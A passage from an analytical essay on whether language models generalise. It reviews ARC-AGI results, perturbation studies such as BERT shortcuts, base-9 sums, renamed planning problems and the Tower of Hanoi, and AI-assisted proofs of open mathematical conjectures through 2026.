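SCAN and the reversal curse both concern rules that a model has encountered many times. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted to test whether a system could work out a rule it had never encountered. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. A program that beats everyone at Go after millions of practice games is highly skilled but not necessarily a quick learner. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Chollet has compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

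The paper came with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The programmer Willison (2024) describes a puzzle in which the solver should draw a line between the single blue squares and turn every rectangle the line crosses blue. The puzzles need only basic ideas about objects and geometry, and people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

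Chollet expected systems that retrieve patterns from their training data to do badly on ARC, because each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples. As he predicted, scaling barely helped for years. The table shows the main results for all three versions of the test. The contest entries and the commercial models were tested on different hidden sets of puzzles, so small differences between their scores mean little.

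| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| 2020 | Contest winner, a search through hand-written operations | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| 2024 | Best contest entry, which kept training on each puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing |
| 2025 | o3, released version | ARC-AGI-2 | 1–2% |
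| 2025 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7%, or 99.9% with its reasoning kept between moves |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3 | 81.2% |
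| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3%, or 100% with its reasoning kept between moves |

The figures up to 2025 come mainly from Chollet and from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper presenting the third version of ARC. Chollet founded the foundation with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. The December 2026 figures are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

### What Chollet said before and after o3

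In 2024, Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field into language models. He also said that beating ARC would not necessarily be progress towards general intelligence if the method went against the spirit of the test. He was worried about systems trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted his remark about OpenAI a month after GPT-6 Astra's result.

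OpenAI's o3 came a few months later. Although it had trained on the public ARC puzzles, Chollet wrote that it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". He did not think it was artificial general intelligence. His test for that, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, was whether people can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

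Chollet noted that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles, including the one with the blue squares, and Willison quotes him as expecting the next version of ARC to bring its score down to perhaps under 30%. The released version of o3, which OpenAI said was not the same as the one Chollet had tested, got 1–2% on it. He was right about o3, but people did not keep their advantage for long. By December 2025 a system from the company Poetiq, built on Gemini 3 Pro, had reached 54%, according to ARC Prize (2025). The Decoder reports that the model writes a program to solve each puzzle, and the system runs the program, checks it and has the errors fixed. A year later four contest teams passed 85%.

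### How new were the puzzles?

The ARC Prize Foundation thinks some of the later scores on the first two versions came from a kind of contamination. The test puzzles were secret, so a model could not have memorised them, but they resembled the public ones. A developer can have a model invent and solve more puzzles of the same type, check the answers and train on the working. After millions of these, a hidden puzzle is no longer very new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but in its working it correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, so it must have seen a lot of ARC data.

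For the third version, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small games and gave no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has up to seven kinds of action, and must find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. To check that two games were different enough, the designers compared programs that solve them. If *p₁* and *p₂* solve one game each and a single program *q* solves both, the games were probably too similar when

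|q| ≤ ½ (|p₁| + |p₂|)

where the bars stand for the length of a program.

In May 2026, the foundation analysed 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. It traced their failures to three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. A sceptic could reasonably have taken this as a sign that models still couldn't learn anything really new.

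Memory was part of the problem. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the software kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software that had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 95.4% on the public games with no change to its weights. The public games are a weaker test than the hidden ones, and the researchers reran the games with low scores and kept the better result. Even so, a gain this large means that the low scores had seriously underestimated what the model could do.

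It also raises the question of who deserves the credit, because the instruction to write down the rules and test them came from people, and it is good advice for learning any game. Keeping a model's own reasoning between moves is a much smaller kind of help, since a human player can also remember the last move. GPT-6 Astra needed only that for its near-perfect score on the foundation's hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote the rules of each game in its own shorthand, which it used to keep track of the game and plan.

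### Pretrained models and the systems built on them

One claim is that a model straight from pretraining does badly at problems unlike its training data when it answers without working through the steps. A second claim, easily confused with the first, is that any system built on such a model must also do badly, because the model only recombines what it has seen.

The first claim has held up fairly well. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest base models in March 2026 still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1, seven years after it came out and despite all the ARC puzzles on the web. But its claim that base models cannot generalise to never-seen tasks at all is too strong. Base models add numbers that they can't have memorised, and GPT-3 did almost as well when Patel and Pavlick rotated the compass.

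The second claim is false. o3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra are all pretrained language models with further training, and by September 2026 Astra could learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. Contamination may explain some of this, because developers could have trained their models on thousands of invented games. The test games would then be less new to Astra than to a person who plays few games. But a system that can quickly learn a new game after practising on many others has learned how to learn games, which is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence, at least for this kind of task.

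Sceptics can still argue that models reason well on a narrower range of tasks than people do. The foundation argued in April 2026 that reasoning models do well only where the base model knows the subject and the training gives an exact signal of success, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) likewise describes AI reasoning as tied to knowledge. This position is more careful than the old one, and the games don't refute it, since a game also has a clear signal of success. But the claim about human reasoning seems exaggerated, because people also reason much better about subjects they know. The foundation plans to aim its fourth version, due in early 2027, at inventing new ideas.

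Chollet can fairly say he never held the second claim in its simplest form. In 2019 he recommended program synthesis, in which a system searches for a program that fits the examples, and he thought o3 was doing something like this in words. So he was largely right about what was missing. His remark about the lost years has held up less well. OpenAI added the missing part to a language model within months, so language models were not the dead end he implied, though nobody can check how fast the field would have moved without them.

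Marcus also saw his view confirmed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the games, and added that the key question was how robust the ability is. Fodor and Pylyshyn could have said much the same, since Astra writes down rules and applies them, as they thought a mind must. But Astra is a neural network that learned to do this from data, which most people who quoted them against neural networks did not expect.

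None of this is direct evidence about language. Chollet designed the puzzles to need no words, and Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.5, which can also discuss Fodor's work, had scored about the same a year earlier on a different set of puzzles.

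## Small changes to familiar problems

Chollet designed his puzzles to be unlike anything in a model's training data. A perturbation test takes less work to create. The tester makes a small change to a problem that a model already solves and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Sceptics have relied heavily on these tests because a person who understands a question usually notices when its facts change.

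### The robustness argument

Grzankowski and colleagues introduce the argument with a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor stops believing that the student has learned arithmetic and looks for another explanation, such as cheating or memorising questions that the tutor kept reusing. For a model M and an ability C, the argument has three steps.

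1. If M has C, M should do reliably well on every type of task for which C is enough.
2. M fails on some task of that type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that M has C, because C is no longer the best explanation of M's successes.

The argument says only that confidence should fall, not by how much.

Adding in base 9 requires knowing what base 9 is as well as how to add, so a good test checks separately that the model has grasped the change. The size of the change also matters. If researchers only swap the names in a story, a model may succeed because its training text contained a near copy. If they change a lot, it may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Grzankowski and colleagues think a sceptic should be able to say how new a problem has to be, and they call this a murky question.

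If a model has learned only surface patterns, its accuracy should drop to the level of guessing when a small change to a familiar problem breaks the pattern, and a bigger model should do better on the original problem but not on the changed one. If it has learned a general procedure, its accuracy should drop only a little, roughly as much as people's does, and the gap between the original and changed problems should shrink when it gets more time to work. If it has learned some of each, its results should fall between these two.

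### Two early cases with BERT

Mitchell and Krakauer take their example of a misleading high score from *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019). One item in the test is an argument that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The model has to pick which of two statements makes this argument work, either that other search engines don't redirect to Google or that they all do. BERT's best run got 77% right, while people without training in the task averaged 80% and trained people 91%.

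Niven and Kao then gave BERT only the two statements, without the argument. It should have had to guess, but its best run still got 71%, thanks to clue words such as "not". Across the whole dataset, when only one option contained "not", that option was correct 61% of the time. Niven and Kao added a reversed copy of every item, in which Google *is* a harmful monopoly and the other statement is correct, so the clue words now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, and they concluded that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

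The robustness argument is strongest here because they also showed directly what BERT was using instead. But the conclusion applies to BERT after training on 1,210 examples of this task, not to language models in general.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. They predicted that the models would use a shortcut and assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This rule was right for 2,158 of the training examples and wrong for 261. To test their prediction, they wrote sentence pairs on which the rule fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

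When asked whether one sentence follows from another, BERT was right on about 84% of ordinary examples. It scored 0% on pairs that differed only in who did what to whom, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". On a sample of the new test, which included such pairs, online workers scored 76% and three linguists scored 97%. Similar workers had scored 92% on the ordinary test. The workers were about equally accurate whether the correct answer was yes or no, whereas BERT and the other models answered yes to nearly every pair in the new test.

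McCoy and colleagues blamed BERT's training examples for its mistakes, since other research had shown that it could tell subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 sentences like those in their test to the training examples, BERT did very well on the test.

Later results support them. According to *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), GPT-3 did no better on this test than RoBERTa, a much smaller relative of BERT, when both had the usual training for the task. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT trained in the usual way scored only 9.5% on the word-overlap items where the shortcut fails, and a method for finding and removing such shortcuts raised this to 54%. So a larger network did not help while the shortcut worked on the training examples.

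In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave the test to base models from Meta and Mistral that had not had the special training, the largest with 405 billion weights. The models did poorly without examples but much better with even one example in the prompt, and larger models had a clear advantage. The researchers found almost none of the test in the training data. They also checked 40 supposed errors by the largest model on ordinary examples, and each involved a sentence that people could reasonably read in more than one way. The 2019 gap has therefore shrunk a great deal, but only for models that see an example first.

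### Sums in base 9

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, where the digits stop at 8, it is 100. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built eleven tests like this, which keep the reasoning the same but change a familiar assumption. They expected a model with a general procedure to do about as well on these tests as on the usual versions, and a model with a procedure tied to the usual conditions to do worse.

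The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit addition when told to think step by step. Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 what number comes after a given one, to check that it had understood the number base.

| Base | Sums right, no solved examples | Sums right, 16 solved examples | Next number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98% |
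| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. Its accuracy seems to have depended on how often each base appeared in the training text. But an accuracy of 38.6% is far above guessing, which would almost never produce the right sum.

The other tests gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly predicted a program's output 73.5% of the time in ordinary Python, but only 24.8% when lists started at 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense. It placed objects correctly on a map 98% of the time, but only 71% when north and south were swapped. Google's PaLM-2 improved from 84% to 95% with the same swap, perhaps because some graphics software counts downwards from the top of the screen.

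Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also found that models and problems with high scores under the usual conditions mostly had high scores under the changed ones, which would be surprising if the usual scores reflected only memory.

Is base 9 simply harder? They admit that there may be no objective way to tell, since base-9 sums have more digits on average. But carrying, the step most likely to go wrong, is no more common. If the last digits of two numbers are random, the chance of a carry in base *b* is

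(b − 1) / 2b

which is 45% in base 10 and about 44% in base 9. What differs is that a learner has met "7 + 5 = 12" thousands of times and "7 + 5 = 13" almost never. Schoolchildren also memorise their number facts in base 10, and most adults would be slower and less accurate in base 9. Wu and colleagues suspect that people given enough time would get over this, but they did not test anyone.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that these tests only require a model to apply a stated change. A harder kind of problem requires it to infer a hidden fact from what happened, then work out what would have happened otherwise. On school maths problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% on the first kind and 68.6% on the second, while Llama 3.3 scored 95.1% and 82.2%. So by 2024 models had become good at applying a simple change to a school problem, but they did worse on problems that needed an extra step.

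Tests of this kind are still hard for newer systems when the questions are open-ended. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), models trace the long-term consequences of imaginary changes to the world, and GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100. The test has no matching questions about the real world, so it doesn't measure robustness. A model could lose points because it handles imaginary premises badly or because long causal explanations are difficult for anyone.

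### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) kept the rules of a task, which Wu and colleagues had changed, and varied how common the answer was. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

One task was a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. It could count thirty letters but not twenty-nine, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

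How common the task was also mattered. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 places is over a hundred times more common on the web than one that shifts them by 12. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not exactly planned from the beginning. With a shift of 12, it produced a sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but was worse at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 10, the difficulty of fifteen questions it had answered wrongly, and it rated every one 1.

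This is one of the better predictions in the debate. McCoy and colleagues derived it from how the models are trained and then tested it. Few people who thought of GPT-4 as a general reasoner would have guessed that a message's content affects how well the model can decode it. McCoy and colleagues did not present this as evidence against understanding, and they say they are agnostic about whether models capture meaning.

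There is also an innocent explanation of part of the effect. Suppose a reader makes occasional mistakes in decoding letters. The best guess at the message then follows Bayes' rule:

P(message | letters) ∝ P(letters | message) × P(message)

The last term favours ordinary sentences, which corrects mistakes in most messages. If a decoded sentence seems to be about building "a bridge of their owl", a sensible reader will change "owl" to "own". GPT-4 did the same in an example where "owl" was right. Similarly, many people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" take it to mean that the daughter got the candle. But favouring ordinary sentences only helps a reader who is unsure of the letters, and a cipher determines every letter. An effect as large as 51% against 13% shows that GPT-4 was decoding unreliably and relying on what sentences usually look like.

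McCoy and colleagues expected people to show the same tendencies to a smaller degree, but they had no human participants.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. This gap was larger in percentage points than GPT-4's, but o1 decoded nearly four times as many of the least probable messages as GPT-4 did. The gap between common and rare versions of a task mostly disappeared. Earlier models had struggled to make acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, but o1 scored 99.9% on this and 100% on ordinary acronyms.

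When McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, some of the gap between common and rare versions came back. Given lists of words that all began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It got the rare acronyms right but used far more tokens to work them out. A person with a general method but less practice at one version of a task behaves in roughly the same way.

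Sensitivity to wording may be the most persistent trace of a language model's training. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), the accuracy of three small reasoning models on maths tests varied by up to 20% depending on the first word or phrase of their reasoning. Those models have at most 8 billion weights, so the figure is a poor guide to the leading systems.

### Transparent bags and the surgeon's son

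Psychologists use stories about mistaken beliefs to test whether children have a theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside and reads the label. A child who understands the story says that Sam expects chocolate. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that the newest GPT models passed such tests about as well as nine-year-olds.

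The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of his versions, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't mislead her. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe there was chocolate inside. This mistake fits a system that had learned how such stories usually go much better than one that tracked Sam's beliefs.

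Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container stories one piece at a time to find out why models failed. Their results suggest that models often did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. If so, the models lacked some common sense about containers, and may have grasped belief better than their failures suggested. A sceptic can answer that working out what people can see is a large part of working out what they believe.

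*Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief stories and did better than people on irony. The stories were probably in its training data, so the scores alone prove little. The researchers also gave altered stories like Ullman's to several hundred people, who failed on about half of the alterations. This is one of the few direct comparisons with people. Some of the "trivial" changes are therefore not trivial, and a model's failure on those is weak evidence that it doesn't understand.

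In the original version of the best-known altered riddle, a father and son are in a car crash. The father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024 the prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that models still gave this answer when the mother was the parent who died, or when the riddle stressed that the surgeon was a man. In 2025 medical researchers found that some commercial models still made the mistake when the riddle explicitly identified the surgeon as the boy's father.

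Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to the way people answer "two" when asked about Moses and the Ark. In both cases the question prompts a familiar answer too quickly. The comparison is fair to a point, but they concede that people may be less vulnerable to this riddle. The only human data are for the original version. In a Boston University study, about 14% of students thought of the mother, which shows how strong the stereotype was but not how people would handle the altered version. Since that version says the surgeon is the boy's father, people would presumably find nothing to solve.

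### Renamed blocks and small kiwis

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has used renaming to test planning. In Blocksworld, the planner has to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks by picking up and putting down one block at a time. The group made a second version, Mystery Blocksworld, with the same structure but misleading names, so that picking up a block became "attack" and putting one down became "succumb". The new names don't affect a planning program that works from the rules.

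Language models did much worse when the names in the problems were changed. In the group's tests of September 2024, the best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, solved 62.6% of the standard problems, but no ordinary model reached even 5% on the renamed ones. The preview version of o1 solved 97.8% of the standard problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. When the names were random strings of letters, it still solved 37.3%. The ordinary models' results are close to what the surface-pattern hypothesis predicts, but a system that relied only on familiar words should not solve a third of the random-letter problems, as o1 did.

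In an earlier study, the group had given 50 people ordinary Blocksworld problems, and 39 found a valid plan. Nobody tested people on the renamed version, which would surely have been much harder for them. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people reason worse about abstract symbols than about familiar situations with the same logic.

In the most recent comparison, from November 2025, Augusto Corrêa and Jendrik Seipp tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on harder planning problems. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. All three models solved fewer problems when the names were scrambled, but the drop was smaller than for earlier models.

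GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in October 2024, did something similar with primary-school maths by turning 100 well-known questions into templates and generating many versions with different names and numbers. Most models scored a little lower on the new versions, and the best, such as GPT-4o, scored almost the same. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 95%, chance alone moves a score by about two points either way, so many of the smaller drops could be noise. Critics also noticed that the new numbers tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder.

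In a second test, the researchers added a remark that sounds relevant but isn't, and scores fell more than in the first. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones. On such questions, accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model, 32 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview.

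Apple's researchers took this as a sign that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. People also assume that a teacher gives numbers for a reason. In a French experiment from around 1980, children heard that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and were asked the captain's age. Most did a sum and gave an age. Nobody concluded that the children could not add. They had learned what school questions are usually like, and the models probably had too. Adults would do better on the kiwi problem, but the researchers did not measure how much better.

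### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 another group at Apple, with several of the same people, published a paper called "The Illusion of Thinking". They didn't alter the puzzles but made them longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least

2ⁿ − 1

moves, so 8 discs need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini did well up to a point and then collapsed to almost zero. Near that point they also wrote less working, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle did not help. The researchers concluded that these models have no general ability to reason that carries over to harder cases.

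The first rebuttal came within days from Alex Lawsen, who listed the chatbot Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen argued that the puzzles with the most discs require more text than a model can output, and that models easily solved the 15-disc puzzle when asked to write a program that prints the moves. The rebuttal's other point was that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three have no solution, but the Apple group had marked the models wrong on them. Lawsen later said that the reply had been partly a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about the river puzzles was correct.

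Output limits explain only part of the result. At about ten tokens a move, 13 discs would need over 80,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the researchers allowed. But 10 discs need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size.

A better explanation is that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, it completes 255 moves without a mistake 77% of the time and 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. At 0.99, the chance of completing 255 is below 8%. Accuracy can therefore collapse on longer puzzles without a sharp loss of ability. Few people could write out a thousand moves by hand without a mistake either, though the Apple paper did not test any. Giving a model the procedure wouldn't help if its problem is following a known procedure for a thousand moves without error.

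In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated Apple's experiments. When they used only river puzzles that have solutions, the models solved ones with more than a hundred pairs of people, which removes the river puzzles from Apple's evidence. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at about eight discs, even when the researchers let them work in stages. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. They gave each move to a separate call to a small language model, told it the strategy, and used voting among several calls to catch errors.

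The results show that the models could apply the rule for moving discs but could not keep applying it for long without help. The Apple group's broader conclusion does not follow, because a careful system that makes rare mistakes would produce the same pattern. The results were still evidence against the common assumption in 2025 that a reasoning model will reliably carry out a procedure it knows.

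### How large a gap each side can accept

These gaps are easier to compare as a share of the original ability that survives the change. If *a* is the accuracy on the familiar version, *b* the accuracy on the changed one and *c* the accuracy of guessing, the share is

(b − c) / (a − c)

A model that only matches surface patterns should score about 0, and one with a perfectly general method should score 1. The cipher rows below compare probable with improbable messages.

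| Change | Model | Familiar | Changed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue words balanced (guessing gives 50%) | BERT, 2019, best run | 77% | 53% | 11% |
| Base 9, no solved examples | GPT-4, 2023 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 39% |
| Base 9, 16 solved examples | GPT-4, 2023 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 88% |
| Improbable messages in cipher | GPT-4, 2023 | 51% | 13% | 25% |
| Improbable messages in cipher | o1-preview, 2024 | 92% | 47% | 51% |
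| Misleading names in Blocksworld | Llama 3.1, 2024 | 62.6% | under 5% | under 8% |
| Misleading names in Blocksworld | o1-preview, 2024 | 97.8% | 52.8% | 54% |

If models had learned only surface patterns, the last column should have stayed near zero. It was near zero for BERT in 2019 and for ordinary models on renamed planning problems as late as 2024. But it was already well above zero for GPT-4 on base-9 sums, and the reasoning models kept about half of their ability on the two tests that had been hardest for their predecessors. Better training and working through problems at greater length should not have narrowed the gaps if the models had no underlying ability to bring out.

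A more moderate sceptic thinks that models combine some general methods with a lot of habit, and that the habits show when a problem is unusual. This view predicted that some sensitivity to probability would remain, and it did in o1. The view is hard to refute, though, because it fits any mix of method and habit unless the sceptic names a figure. It would be weakened if the gaps between familiar and unusual problems disappeared even on problems hard enough to cause frequent errors, but McCoy and colleagues found the gaps again in o1 on problems that hard.

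Defenders can accept that models do worse on altered problems if people do worse by as much. The online workers scored 16 points lower on the misleading sentence pairs than on ordinary ones, and people failed on about half of the altered belief stories. But only a few of the tests have human figures. Without them, defenders and sceptics are both guessing about whether people would also stumble. The defenders' position would be weak if models still did much worse after solved examples and plenty of working time, on a change that hardly troubles people. The surgeon riddle came closest to this in 2025.

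Matching people exactly is also a questionable standard, because some features of human reasoning are essential to an ability and others are accidental, and there is no agreed way to tell which are which. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. A model that adds perfectly in base 10 and fairly well in base 9 may understand addition about as well as most adults, or it may be using a method that no adult uses. We can't tell which from its scores, and in either case it could be reasonable to say that the model understands addition to some extent.

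## New mathematical proofs

A model that adds in base 9 is applying a method people already know, whereas mathematicians look for new results, such as a proof of a conjecture (a statement they suspect is true but have not proved). Many sceptics thought a program trained to predict text could not help much with this. By December 2026, language models had settled hundreds of open questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

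### What people expected

In *GPT-3*, published in November 2020, Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti gave the model a small mathematics test. It correctly solved x + 4 = 10, but answered 50000 when asked to solve x + 40000 = 100000. Floridi and Chiriatti attributed the error to its reliance on statistical patterns, and called the idea that GPT-3 was the beginning of general artificial intelligence "merely uninformed science fiction".

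A published reply, *Imitating Imitation*, objects that OpenAI had already reported the weakness with long numbers, and that the test left out what GPT-3 could do with shorter ones. GPT-3 got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, while a version with 13 billion weights, about a thirteenth of the size, got around 10% on three-digit problems. Floridi and Chiriatti were right about GPT-3's arithmetic with long numbers, but the comparison between the two sizes was a better guide to what happened next.

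Scott Alexander had used the same comparison in a February 2019 post, which *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes at length. Alexander expected GPT-2 to fail to add 4,008 and 2,006, but a similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power to succeed. He also imagined a version with almost unlimited resources continuing the prompt "P != NP" with a proof. That conjecture, that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, was still open in late November 2026.

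In September 2024, according to Häggström, Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. But expecting a long wait was not a sign of the deflationary view, since people with far more faith in the technology expected one too. The mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the proof appeared, and the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 days before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July, though many forecasters there rarely update.

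### From exam questions to open problems

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Two other companies used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Lean's timeline, Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold level and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver.

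FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024, is harder. Specialists wrote its problems, many of which would take them hours or days, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2%. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, nearly three times what Todd had forecast for the end of the year. Progress was slower on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. Google DeepMind's *AI Co-Mathematician*, a system in which a mathematician directs several lines of work at once, set a record of 48% there. But FrontierMath grades only final answers, so a model can get credit for an answer without having a proof.

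FirstProof, a challenge from February 2026, required proofs for ten research questions whose solutions the organisers had not yet published. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system solved six of them without human help, though experts disagreed about one of the six.

Later results concerned questions that nobody had answered.

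| Date | Result | What people did | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations for flowing fluids (OpenAI) | Disputed | Lean |
| October 2026 | Hundreds of open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture (OpenAI) | Mostly wrote a single prompt for each | Lean for some |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis (Claude and Levent Alpöge) | Months of expert guidance | Lean and several separate checkers |
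| December 2026 | A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture (Google DeepMind) | One mathematician guided the system | Lean |

Counts of the October results range from 372 to 722. The point about single prompts comes from Quanta Magazine, as summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved another old conjecture, Valiant's VP ≠ VNP, within hours of each other. The two proofs give different bounds (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

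The Cohen–Lenstra result shows how specific these questions can be. Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way. In a larger system that includes √−5, this fails, since

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

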